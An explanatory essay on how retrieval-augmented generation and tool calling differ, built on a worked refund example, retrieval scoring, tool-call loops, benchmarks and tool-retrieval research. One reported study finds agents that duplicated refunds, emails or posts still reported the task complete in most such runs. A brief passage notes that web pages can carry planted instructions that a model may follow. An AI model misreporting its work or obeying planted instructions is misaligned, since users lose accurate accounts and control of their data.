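# Tool calling and retrieval-augmented generation: how they differ and where they overlap

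## How language models use documents and programs outside themselves

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. When the model answers a question, it can therefore use only its weights and the text it is given, called the prompt or context.

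Developers often extend a model by adding to the text it reads, and two well-known ways of doing this are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tool calling. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. In tool calling, the model writes a request to run an external program, such as a calculator, a database query, a live price feed or another model. Other software runs the program and returns the result as text for the model to read. Much of the disagreement about how the two differ arises because a program that searches documents can also be called as a tool.

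### What a model can do from its weights

A language model can say where the Louvre is without looking anything up. It draws on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights (its parameters) alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that such facts seem to be stored in one set of the network's connections, its feedforward layers.

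The textbook's first objection to relying on the weights is hallucination, an answer that reads well but is false. It cites a 2024 test in which models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of legal questions. Those figures are old for this field, but two of the textbook's other points don't depend on them. A model can get a fact wrong because it fails to recall it, even when its weights hold it. A model's confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy, so a wrong answer may come with no sign of doubt.

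Other facts were never in the weights. A model has no record of anything that happened after its training ended. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example "Who is the president today?", a question that is hard for a model without tools but that one web search can answer. The weights also lack private material, such as personal email, medical records, and a company's internal documents.

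Language models are also unreliable at exact computation, such as long sums. A model generates the digits of an answer as likely next tokens, just as it generates other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that every digit is right. Lambert's example is π to 50 digits, which a model may get wrong from memory but a short program can compute without that risk. Other requests require an action, such as renaming the files in someone's downloads folder, which a model can't perform with its weights alone.

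### A refund request in Portuguese

Most of these gaps appear in one invented example. A customer in Lisbon writes in Portuguese to an American online shop, asking whether she can return a $340 purchase and how many euros she will get back.

The model's weights will take it some of the way. It can read Portuguese, recognise a question about a refund, and set up a percentage. But the shop's returns policy is a document in the shop's own corpus, written in English, and it says that customers may return goods within 30 days, less a 15% fee. The order itself, with its price and date, is a row in a database. The exchange rate changes all day and comes from a live service; say it stands at 0.92 euros to the dollar (the rate is made up). Then someone or something has to do the sum:

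340 × 0.85 × 0.92 = 265.88 euros

Finally, the shop might prefer to have a separate translation model write the reply, if that model writes better Portuguese than the main model or costs less.

A model without access to these documents and programs could still answer fluently. It might describe a returns policy typical of online shops but wrong for this one, and the customer would have no way to tell. The steps also depend on one another. Nobody can calculate the refund before finding the fee, and the order date is useful only when compared with the 30-day limit.

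### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages, since whole documents are too long to compare with a question or paste into a prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Where the software cuts the text can affect the answer. If the shop's 30-day rule lands in one passage and the 15% fee in the next, a search that finds only the first will support an answer that is true but omits the fee, and the customer will pay 51 dollars she did not expect.

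The software then builds an index, a data structure that makes the corpus quick to search. When a question comes in, the retriever scores the passages against it and adds the best few, the "top k", to the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin's schematic prompt lists the k passages one after another, followed by an instruction to answer the question from these texts. The model then generates its answer and can cite the passage it used, so the reader can check it.

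The ranking is critical because the model receives only the passages that the retriever selects. There are two main ways to rank passages.

**Lexical ranking** compares words. The usual formula is BM25, which Jurafsky and Martin write as a sum over the words t of the question:

score = Σ log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf)

N is the number of passages in the corpus and df the number that contain the word, so a rare word counts for more. In a corpus of 1,000 passages, a word found in ten of them gets a weight of 2 (taking logarithms to base 10), and a word found in all of them gets zero. The term tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage being scored, L is that passage's length, and Lavg is the average passage length. The constant k (not the k of "top k") controls how quickly the benefit of repetition levels off. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length,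 one occurrence gives the fraction 0.45 and ten give 0.89. The constant b, often 0.75, controls how much to lower the scores of long passages. An inverted index, which lists the passages that contain each word, lets the retriever skip every passage that shares no word with the question.

That last convenience is also a weakness, because BM25 finds nothing when the question and the answer use different words. The refund request is an extreme case, since a question in Portuguese and a policy in English share almost no words.

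**Dense ranking** tries to compare meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a companion network does the same for the question. Training moves a question's embedding towards those of passages that answer it and away from the rest. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used embeddings of 768 numbers and scored each passage by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Its example is the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A dense retriever can connect "bad guy" with "villain", which word matching struggles to do. With encoders trained on both languages, this method could also connect the Portuguese question to the English policy.

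A single network that processes the question and passage together estimates relevance more accurately than two separate encoders, but it would have to process the whole corpus again for every question. With separate encoders, the software can embed all the passages in advance and embed only the question when it is asked. Some systems use separate encoders to pick candidates and then a single network to reorder them.

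On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the dense retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues placed a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, which matches words. On the SQuAD question set, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this was because the people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. Adding the two methods' scores did better than either alone on SQuAD (71.5%) but slightly worse than dense retrieval alone on Natural Questions. A shop whose customers quote product codes would have good reason to keep word matching.

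### The 2020 formula and what became of it

Lewis and colleagues did not just paste passages into a prompt. They made retrieval part of the model's probability calculation:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the top k passages. Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z one passage. The first factor, p(z | x), is the retriever's probability for the passage given the question, computed from the dot product of their embeddings. The second, p(y | x, z), is the generator's probability of writing that answer given the question and the passage. The formula uses ≈ because it leaves out the rest of the 21 million passages, nearly all of which would add almost nothing to the sum.

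For the fee question, the retriever might give the current policy a probability of 0.7 and an outdated page from a free-returns promotion 0.3. The generator gives "15%" a probability of 0.9 after reading the policy and 0.1 after reading the promotion page, so the total for "15%" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. "No fee" might get 0.05 from the policy and 0.8 from the promotion page, for a total of 0.275. The correct answer, "15%", still has the higher total, but the outdated page lowers it.

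Because the retriever's probability appears in the formula, training on a wrong answer adjusts the retriever as well as the generator, and nobody has to label the right passage. Lewis and colleagues updated only the question encoder and kept the passage embeddings fixed, so they didn't have to rebuild the index. On held-out development questions from Natural Questions, accuracy was 44.0% with the trained retriever, compared with 41.2% with a frozen one.

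Lewis and colleagues also tested a variant that reweights the retrieved passages at every token, so one answer can draw on several. Asked to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the model relied on one passage as it began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. Its preference for a passage faded after the first token of each title. They took this to mean that the generator could finish the titles from its weights, mixing retrieved text and parametric knowledge in a single sentence. When they gave the same generator "The Sun" with no passages, it completed the title.

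On the Natural Questions test set, the RAG system scored 44.5% with a 400-million-parameter generator, while an 11-billion-parameter model answering without retrieval scored 34.5%. Even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was right 11.8% of the time, so it was also using knowledge stored in its weights.

The experiment most relevant to the refund case concerned changing facts. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same model who held each one, swapping only the index behind it:

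| Index the model searched | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the documents changed the answers without retraining. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) still lists this among the method's main benefits. The shop's answers will reflect a new returns policy once someone replaces the document and re-indexes it. Until then, they will be out of date.

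Most systems called RAG today have dropped the 2020 formula and put all k passages into one prompt. Manning's *Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge tasks* calls this "naive RAG" and the 2020 method "canonical RAG". Naive RAG uses the retriever's scores only to choose the passages, and the retriever and the model usually come from different developers and were never trained together. Newer models read long prompts well enough that this simpler method often works. Retrieval was a term in the model's own probability of an answer in 2020, but now it is mostly a step that other software performs before the model starts. In the basic version, a search runs for every message, even one that only says thank you, though many systems now search only when some signal triggers it.

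### A tool call, step by step

Tool calling begins when the shop's software puts a list of available tools into the prompt along with the customer's message. Each tool has a name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes and their types. For the exchange rate, this might be a tool named get_exchange_rate that "returns the current rate between two currencies" and needs two currency codes. The model sees this description but not the program itself, so a vague description leads to bad calls.

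If the model's next step should be to look up the rate, it writes a call in place of ordinary prose. Formats vary between companies, but the substance is much the same everywhere. In the style of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "input": { "from": "USD", "to": "EUR" }
}
```

This is only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the name and arguments, runs the matching program, and gets back 0.92. That software may belong to the shop or, as is common for web search and running code, to the company that hosts the model.

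The software then adds the result to the context, with the id so that the model can match the result to the call, and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling* specifies that the software sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output together. The model may then write another call or the answer. Lambert shows the controlling program in about ten lines of code, which run the model, stop if it has called no tools, and otherwise run the tools, append the results and repeat.

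The software returns errors the same way. If the currency service is down, the model receives a message marked as an error and can tell the customer to try later. If a call lacks a required argument, the message names the missing argument, and the model usually tries again.

In the refund case, the model could request the order and the exchange rate together, since neither depends on the other. The calculator call has to wait for both, and for the fee. So even a simple refund takes two or three rounds, and each round adds delay. Results also take up space in the context, which is limited. A search tool that returns thirty long pages can leave too little room for the rest of the conversation, so systems have to shorten long results.

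Models need training to learn when a call is worth making, how to write its arguments, and how to use the result. Lambert explains that developers exclude the tool's output from the loss that training minimises, so the model learns to write the call but not to predict the reply. An exchange rate, for example, should come from the service every time, because a rate guessed by the model could mislead the user.

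A tool can also change things. Anthropic lists sending an email, writing a file and updating a record among the jobs that require one. The shop could give its model a tool that issues the refund. A mistake would then cost the shop money, whereas a badly chosen passage would only have led to a wrong sentence.

In the refund case, the policy seems to suit RAG and the exchange rate seems to suit a tool. The order record and the translation are harder to classify, and the shop could also put its policy search behind a tool. There are three main views of how the two methods differ. One is that they differ in kind, because retrieval gives the model text to read from a fixed collection, while tools compute, fetch live data and act. Another is that retrieval is one tool among many, since a search takes an input and returns an output like any other program. The third is that the difference lies in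 whether a pipeline searches on every question or the model chooses when to search as it works.

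## The view that retrieval and tool calling are different in kind

People who hold this view distinguish retrieval from tool calling by where the answer comes from. A retriever can return only text that somebody has already written and put into the corpus. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *From Matching to Generation*, a survey of information retrieval with generative models. They write that retrieval methods "rely on the existence of information within an external corpus of documents", and so handle quickly changing facts poorly. Tools can fetch the latest financial data or news, and can also do tasks that retrieval cannot, such as translating a text or generating an image.

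*MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a system that answers questions on drug treatment, distinguishes retrieval from tool calling by what each can do. Retrieval works on "a fixed corpus", while tool calling gives a model "specialized retrieval" and can also stand in for abilities the model would otherwise need itself. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), which is about picking the right tool from a large catalogue, argues that tools "differ fundamentally from documents" because they have a formal structure, a computer can run them, and they have to match the user's intent precisely.

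The refund case shows why the argument is strong. No retriever could return 265.88 euros, because no document in the shop's corpus contains that figure. A better encoder changes which passages the retriever picks, but they all still come from the corpus. A program that multiplies three numbers can return a result that is not in the corpus.

### What goes in and what comes out

The shop's returns policy existed before the customer wrote, and the retriever would supply the same passage to anyone who asked about returns. The refund figure was new, because a program worked it out for her order, and so was the reply in Portuguese. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of tools into perception (collecting information from the environment), action (changing the environment) and computation, which includes both calculators and translators.

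The requests differ too. A dense retriever accepts any string, and a clumsy query usually lowers the right passage a few places in the ranking. A tool needs the arguments set out in its schema. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside programs, and its *Tools* (2026) requires the server to validate what the model sends. Validation catches malformed requests but not mistaken ones. If the model swaps the two currency codes, the request is still valid, and the service returns 1.087, the correct rate for the swapped pair, instead of 0.92. The customer would then be told that she is getting 314.13 euros, about 48 too many.

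Retrieved text is also only as recent as the index. This hardly matters for a returns policy that changes once a year. But suppose the shop indexed a page of exchange rates on Monday, when the rate was 0.92, and by Friday the rate was 0.90. The correct refund on Friday would be 260.10 euros, but the retriever would still return Monday's rate, which gives 265.88 euros.

Retrieval also returns a ranked list, which can be partly right. Suppose the 30-day limit and the 15% fee are in separate passages, and the top five include only the one with the limit. Recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found, is then 50%, and precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, is 20%. The model gets no signal that a passage is missing, whereas a tool call is supposed to end in either a result or an error message.

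A tool's answer can also be partly right, and the model may have no more warning than when a retrieved list is missing a passage. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe operations that apply only some of their effects while the service reports success. *SilentProbe* (2026) studies production services that fail silently when models use them as tools.

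### Actions that can happen twice

Mansoor and colleagues represent a tool call as four things: the action, the response the model receives, the state of the world before, and the state of the world after. The two states are the same for a search but different for a refund, and the response to a refund may not report the change correctly.

Suppose the model calls a payment service to refund 289 dollars (the price less the fee) and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The refund may have gone through, or the request may never have reached the service. The model gets the same timeout either way. If it tries again, the shop could refund 578 dollars on a 340-dollar order. Payment companies' standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the request so that the service issues the refund only once, even if the request arrives several times (Finix, *Prevent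 Duplicate Refunds*, 2023). According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, requests that only read data need no key, since repeating them changes nothing.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often models make this mistake by simulating six services, including billing, email and social media posts, and making some of the calls fail. A ledger recorded every action that took effect over 25,930 runs with nine models, which were told to do everything exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate,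 the model reported that it had completed the task.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. A refund request that times out might never run, or it might run ten minutes later. Until then, every check gives the same result in both cases, so the model has no basis for acting differently. To get the job done in the first case, the model has to send the request again, and if it does so within the ten minutes, the same action leads to two refunds in the second case.

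Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every action accepted a key, 92% of runs were correct in about one minute. The refund call in Li's sandbox was designed to be safe to repeat, and the duplicates came mostly from actions such as emails and posts, where each call creates a new item. A shop could build its own refund tool with or without that protection.

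This difference is the strongest argument for the view, because it affects who should approve a call. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on the labels that developers can attach to tools, explains that software should assume an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. By contrast, few people would want to approve every search of a returns policy.

### Testing a frozen corpus and a live service

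If a developer freezes the corpus and the retriever, the same query will return the same passages next year. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *BrowseComp-Plus* for hard questions that models had previously answered by searching the live web. They collected 100,195 documents, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking which ones supported the answers. After the checks, 830 questions remained. With the record of supporting documents, they could calculate recall, which nobody can do for the live web because there is no list of every relevant page.

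They could also change only the retriever. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1% with a newer dense retriever, while recall rose from 61.7% to 79.0%. The model and documents were the same, so the gain must come from the better retriever. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses a Wikipedia snapshot dated 1 July 2026 for much the same reason.

Live services are harder to test. Wang and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns "sunny" today and may return "cloudy" tomorrow, so a stored reference answer goes out of date. They reviewed nine benchmarks that collect many tools, and five of them didn't run the calls but compared the model's call with the expected one. Hosting that many services costs money, and the services may fail or give unstable results.

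That is a crude test. For the refund, the expected call might fetch the dollar-to-euro rate. A model that fetched the euro-to-dollar rate and divided by it would calculate the same refund but fail the test. Wang and colleagues suggest running a reference program at the same moment as the model's and comparing the results, which would handle a changing exchange rate.

Later benchmarks have mostly tried to run the calls. Some freeze the service, as Chen and colleagues froze the web. ToolBench called real services, which proved unstable. Its successor, StableToolBench, stores past replies and uses a language model to simulate the services. *I-PTC* (2026) uses ten simulated services for jobs such as booking rides and sending payments. Given the same starting state and calls, they always return the same results. Benchmarks can also check what the model has changed in a simulation, which recall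 can't measure. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026) that closely resembles the refund case, a customer wants returns, an exchange and refunds on five items from one order. The model passes only if the completed refunds cover exactly the items that qualify, in the correct amounts, and the customer has received a reply.

A simulation leaves out faults that nobody thought to simulate. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) therefore runs its 1,000 tasks against live services, with their rate limits and temporary errors, and fixes only the version of the software that connects to them. According to *MultiVerse* (2026), however, these tasks only read data. Issuing real refunds on every run would be expensive, so the most realistic tests tend to leave out the most consequential actions.

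Whether a test can be repeated depends on whether the system behind the call changes, and this does not match the division between retrieval and tools neatly. A calculator gives the same answer every time, and *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) contrasts it with web search on this point. Chen and colleagues gave the models their frozen corpus through a search tool, so every search in their experiment was both repeatable retrieval and a tool call.

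### How fixed is a fixed corpus?

The most obvious objection is that corpora change. Li, Jin and colleagues themselves note that in practice the documents available for retrieval are "continuously updated and expanded". The reply is that "fixed" means fixed while the system answers a question. Updates then don't undermine the distinction, because each answer rests on one version of the documents.

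With this reply the definition holds, but it also covers many things that people call tools. The customer's order record won't normally change in the few seconds it takes to answer her either, and the exchange rate might change, but only trivially. So the age of the data seems to me a matter of degree, because a corpus that the shop re-indexed every minute would be nearly as fresh as a live feed.

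Web search is harder to classify. From the caller's point of view it has no fixed corpus, and pages can change during a long research task, so Li, Jin and colleagues list Google and Bing among the tools. But web search takes a query in ordinary words, returns a ranked list of existing text, can be partly right, and changes nothing. It differs from a search of the shop's own documents only in how fresh and stable its contents are. A definition that counts one search as retrieval and the other as tool calling is consistent, but it separates things that work in nearly the same way.

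Many tools also only read data. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of customer service tasks, labels each tool as reading, writing or computing. Searching the knowledge base and fetching a customer's record count as reading, while opening a new case counts as writing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview* (2026) defines tools as functions that let models "perform actions or retrieve information". The protocol has a separate category, resources, for material such as file contents that the application itself attaches. Reading is not always harmless. According to the MCP post on labels, a web page or calendar entry can contain instructions planted by an attacker, and a model that also has access to private data and a way to send messages may follow them.

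I think the view is right that finding a passage in the returns policy and paying out a refund are different kinds of operation. A developer who ignores that will retry the wrong things and ask for approval in the wrong places. But I think the view is wrong to label this a difference between retrieval and tool calling. The difference is between looking up stored information and either computing something new or changing the world, and tool calling covers all three.

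Cofala and colleagues' own usage fits this reading. They describe TxAgent, the tool-calling system in their paper, as "iterative retrieval-augmented generation" and say that tool calling "builds upon the RAG structure". TxAgent's tools mainly look up facts about drugs and diseases in medical databases, so these descriptions don't contradict the paper's sentence about the fixed corpus.

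## The view that retrieval is one tool among many

On this view, searching the shop's returns policy and fetching the exchange rate are both tool calls, and a basic RAG system is a model with a single tool. Two surveys of the field take this position, but the original kind of RAG uses a tool under only one survey's definition.

### Two definitions of a tool

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) defines a tool as a module outside the model, "typically called using a rule or a special token", whose output goes into the model's context. A special token is a marker the model writes to signal a call. A rule is a condition the developer sets, and it needs nothing from the model. The paper's examples include a document retriever, which fetches information, and a robotic arm, which affects the world. It discusses both kinds of tool together because a model can call them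 in the same way. For example, writing Python code that does a sum looks much like writing Python code that moves the arm.

Wang and colleagues define a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model, where "the LM generates the function calls and input arguments". They wanted a definition that would cover more of the recent work. A function here is anything that turns an input into an output; for example, plus_one turns 1 into 2. The program behind the interface may be ordinary code or another neural network. Their examples of tools include a web search engine, a program that runs database queries, and a retriever, which takes a query and returns a document.

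"What Are Tools Anyway?" divides the uses of tools into perception, action and computation, and one tool can have several of these uses. This helps explain why a retriever counts as a tool. A search engine computes when it measures how similar documents are to the query and selects the closest, and it also perceives when it fetches text from the web that the model didn't have.

The same is true of the shop's policy search, which computes a ranking and then returns the sentence about the 15% fee. This makes the distinction between looking things up and computing only slightly less clear, since the fee was already in the policy.

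### Whether a fixed pipeline uses a tool

Wang and colleagues conclude that RAG systems "can be seen as using a retriever tool". This is clearly true when the model calls the search itself. In a fixed pipeline, software searches for every message before the model generates anything. The claim then conflicts with their own definition of a tool, which requires the model to write the call and its arguments.

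Mialon and colleagues' definition covers this case, because "search on every message" is a rule. It covers a good deal else too, as a few cases show:

| What happens | A tool if a rule may trigger it? | A tool if the model must write the call? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a call to search the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Software searches the policy for every message | Yes | No |
| The model writes a call to get today's date | Yes | Yes |
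| Software adds today's date to every prompt | Yes | No |

The RAG system of 2020 doesn't fit either definition neatly. Lewis and colleagues trained part of its retriever together with its generator, so it is hard to call the retriever external. RETRO, a 2022 model, reads retrieved text through special attention layers rather than in its prompt, so that text doesn't enter the context in the ordinary sense. Mialon and colleagues still put both systems in their chapter on tools.

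Their definition covers both these systems and other tool users, but they also notice a difference between them. In the retrieval-augmented models they review, the query is the prompt, and the retriever runs every time. They describe a model that only takes in a query as a "passive agent", which becomes more active once it can write its own queries.

### What a broad definition leaves out

Treating retrieval as a tool lets the shop's developer handle policy searches with the code that already handles exchange-rate calls. To add a second collection, such as shipping rules, the developer writes one more tool description. The model can also look up the fee and pass it to a calculator in the same conversation.

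The word "tool" becomes less useful when it covers everything that software adds to a prompt. A line of code that inserts today's date is then a tool, and almost no deployed model works without tools. The word "agent" also becomes broader. Wang and colleagues start from a textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. They suggest that a model with perception tools qualifies, while one with only computation tools arguably doesn't. If every retriever is a perception tool, then even the simplest RAG system is an agent, though few people would call it one.

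The broad definition also makes faults harder to locate. Suppose the model wrongly tells the customer that returns are free. In a fixed pipeline, the shop would check how the software split the policy, whether the index is current, how the retriever ranked the passages, and whether the model misread them. If the model writes its own searches, the shop would also check whether it searched at all and whether it worded the query badly. "The system used a retriever tool" describes both cases, so it doesn't help the shop choose which checks to run.

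The view is therefore correct about the interface, since a developer can wrap any retriever as a tool. But a system with a retriever is doing tool calling only if the model writes the call. Wang and colleagues' definition is the more useful one because it includes this condition.

### Searching for tools as if they were documents

Tool calling, in turn, often depends on retrieval. A system with four tools can describe all of them in every prompt. Wang and colleagues say that a model can choose directly from a small number of tools, such as five to ten, but that systems with hundreds often add a retrieval step. This step, called tool retrieval, ranks the tool descriptions against the request and puts the best few in the prompt. It is the same procedure as RAG, except that the corpus consists of tool descriptions.

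*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ordinary retrievers find the right tools for a task. Its benchmark, ToolRet, merges more than 30 existing datasets and contains 43,215 tools and 7,615 tasks. The tool descriptions look like ordinary passages, and most are under 200 tokens, about the length of the Wikipedia passages that retrievers usually search.

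The retrievers still did badly. They were measured by nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right items appear near the top of a retriever's first ten results. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8, and BM25 scored 22.3. ColBERT, a dense retriever that does well on document search, scored 19.5. A task often needs several tools, and NV-Embed-v1 placed all of them in its top ten for only about 32% of tasks. Reordering the results with a slower, more thorough model helped little, and in one case lowered the score to 28.9.

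Shi and colleagues offer several reasons. Requests and tool descriptions share few words. On a measure of this overlap, ToolRet scores 0.06, against 0.27 for MTEB, a standard collection of retrieval tests. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to "make this audio recording high quality". The relevant tool is lfilter, whose description mentions only filtering data along one dimension with an IIR or FIR filter. Most retrievers were also trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, whereas a tool description doesn't answer the request but describes something that might help.

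Shi and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what sort of tool to look for. NV-Embed-v1's score rose to 42.7 and BM25's to 36.5. These gains are probably larger than a working system would achieve, because GPT-4o wrote the sentences to describe the correct tools, which nobody knows in advance in real use. In one respect, however, the benchmark may understate the retrievers' performance. It combines tools from many sources and counts only the tool listed in the original dataset, even though some of the others do nearly the same job.

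Models complete fewer tasks when tool retrieval is poor. On the single-tool tasks of ToolBench, a large set of real web services, GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% with a hand-picked set of tools and 50.6% with tools found by a standard dense retriever. Training retrievers on more than 200,000 examples of requests and their tools raised the pass rates of two models by 10% to 20%. Retrievers that score higher on ordinary document search also tend to score higher on ToolRet (a correlation of 0.79). Finding tools therefore looks like a harder form of document retrieval, and the usual methods get better at it with the right training data.

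### Planning before searching

If the user's words don't resemble the description of the right tool, the model can first describe the tool it needs, and the software can search with that description instead. Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Plan or Retrieve First?*, compared this with searching directly, using 46,984 ToolBench services and returning five each time. In the plan-first version, the model invents names for the tools it wants and gives a reason for each, and the retriever looks for the closest real tools.

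Searching directly was better for requests that needed a single tool, and planning first was better for requests that needed several:

| Type of request | Recall, searching directly | Recall, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Several tools in one category | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| Several tools across categories | 16.0% | 17.2% |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Recall is low throughout, partly because the reference solutions for requests within one category call 6.5 services on average, more than five places can hold.

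Two examples show why the result reverses. For "programming memes from Reddit", the model invented a tool called reddit_api_client, which left out "programming memes", the most useful words in the request. The search then missed the real tool, whose name contains the words "Programming Memes Reddit". For a request to monitor the status of video uploads, searching with the request itself found neither of the two services needed, while searching with the invented names found both.

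Planning first also roughly doubled the tokens used, and the model has to finish planning before any search can start. When Zhang and colleagues let the direct search return ten tools instead of five, its recall on requests within one category reached 18.6%, nearly the same as planning first with five. A developer with room in the prompt might prefer the longer list, although it would include more irrelevant descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the direct search's top score to choose a method, since a high score usually means the user has named the tool, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't run any of the services, so their results cover only the model's plans, not finished tasks.

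A single round of planning can't reveal that one tool depends on another. Fang and Glass give the example of a user who types "modify password". The tool that changes passwords requires a token from another tool, GetUserToken, but nothing in the request indicates that this second tool is needed. Their system, ToolQP, uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters to split the request into steps, search for tools for each step, read the results and search again. On ToolRet datasets unlike the ones it was trained on, ToolQP raised nDCG@10 from 29.8 to 36.9. When a larger model called the tools ToolQP had found, its pass rate rose from 51.9% to 60.2% on one set of tasks and from 40.3% to 48.3% on another.

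*FitText* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search for tools again in the middle of a task. In an example similar to the shop's refund, a search for tools to refund a cancelled flight finds the one that issues refunds but misses the tools for the booking, the flight's status and the refund policy, without which the refund call can't go through. The model then writes a description of the tool it is missing. In the fullest version, it writes several descriptions, keeps those that best match real tools, and combines and revises them over a few rounds.

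With 16,464 services to choose from, GPT-5.4-mini passed 57.6% of tasks when the software searched once with the user's request, 62.1% when it searched once with a description the model had written, and 84.3% with the full method. The same model judged whether each task had succeeded, so the absolute figures should be read with some caution. Zheng and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is more informative. The model picked a wrong first tool about equally often under every method, but its chance of recovering changed. On one set of tasks that needed several tools, when the first tool was wrong, the search results included the correct one in about 7% of cases with a single search and 83% with the full method. Some of that improvement must come from searching more often.

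Even strong models make many errors when choosing tools from a large catalogue. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 16,000 tools and scored their choices with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.56. On the hardest requests, which combine tools from different categories, GPT-5.5 scored 0.32.

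Dai and colleagues also treat RAG and search-as-a-tool as separate methods, and compare them on the same task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.19 when software searched the catalogue once and gave it the results, but 0.10 when it operated the search engine itself. Qwen3-4B did slightly better operating the search engine itself, scoring 0.41 against 0.39. After Dai and colleagues trained the models to search, by rewarding them for finding tools they hadn't already found, they scored 0.51 and 0.53. A retriever may be a tool by definition, but how much a model gains from operating one depends on its ability to search.

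### A system that retrieves its tools: TxAgent

TxAgent combines both relations, because it uses retrieval to find tools and then uses the tools to retrieve facts. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, built it to answer questions about drug treatment. Its catalogue, ToolUniverse, has 211 tools that query medical sources such as the US drug regulator's database of labels and Open Targets, which links diseases to genes and proteins. Cofala and colleagues describe how it handles a question such as which side effects matter for a pregnant woman taking a certain drug:

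1. The main model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that Gao and colleagues trained further for this work, rewrites the question to bring out what it needs, in this case side effects.
2. A smaller model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, compares the rewritten question with the description of every tool by the similarity of their embeddings. It returns the names of the ten closest. Gao and colleagues call this step ToolRAG.
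3. The main model chooses among the ten and fills in the arguments, such as the drug's name. It can make several calls in one round.
4. ToolUniverse runs the calls, and the software adds the results to the main model's context.
5. The main model either starts another round or gives its answer.

The later rounds matter when no single tool can answer the question. Gao and colleagues show TxAgent looking for proteins that breast cancer drugs might target. It first calls a tool that returns the disease's identification code. Its next search of the catalogue, which makes sense only after that call, is for tools that connect diseases to proteins. It picks one called get_associated_targets and ranks the returned proteins by their scores.

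Gao and colleagues argue that RAG takes a lot of work when facts change often, because its store of embeddings must be kept up to date, whereas TxAgent queries live databases. One of their examples is Bizengri, a cancer drug that the US regulator approved in December 2024, a year after the main model's knowledge ends. TxAgent looked up the label and gave the approved uses correctly. However, ToolRAG is also an embedding search, the method they criticise. It works here because the 211 tool descriptions change only when somebody edits the catalogue, while drug labels change often.

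### Experiments from the CURE-Bench competition

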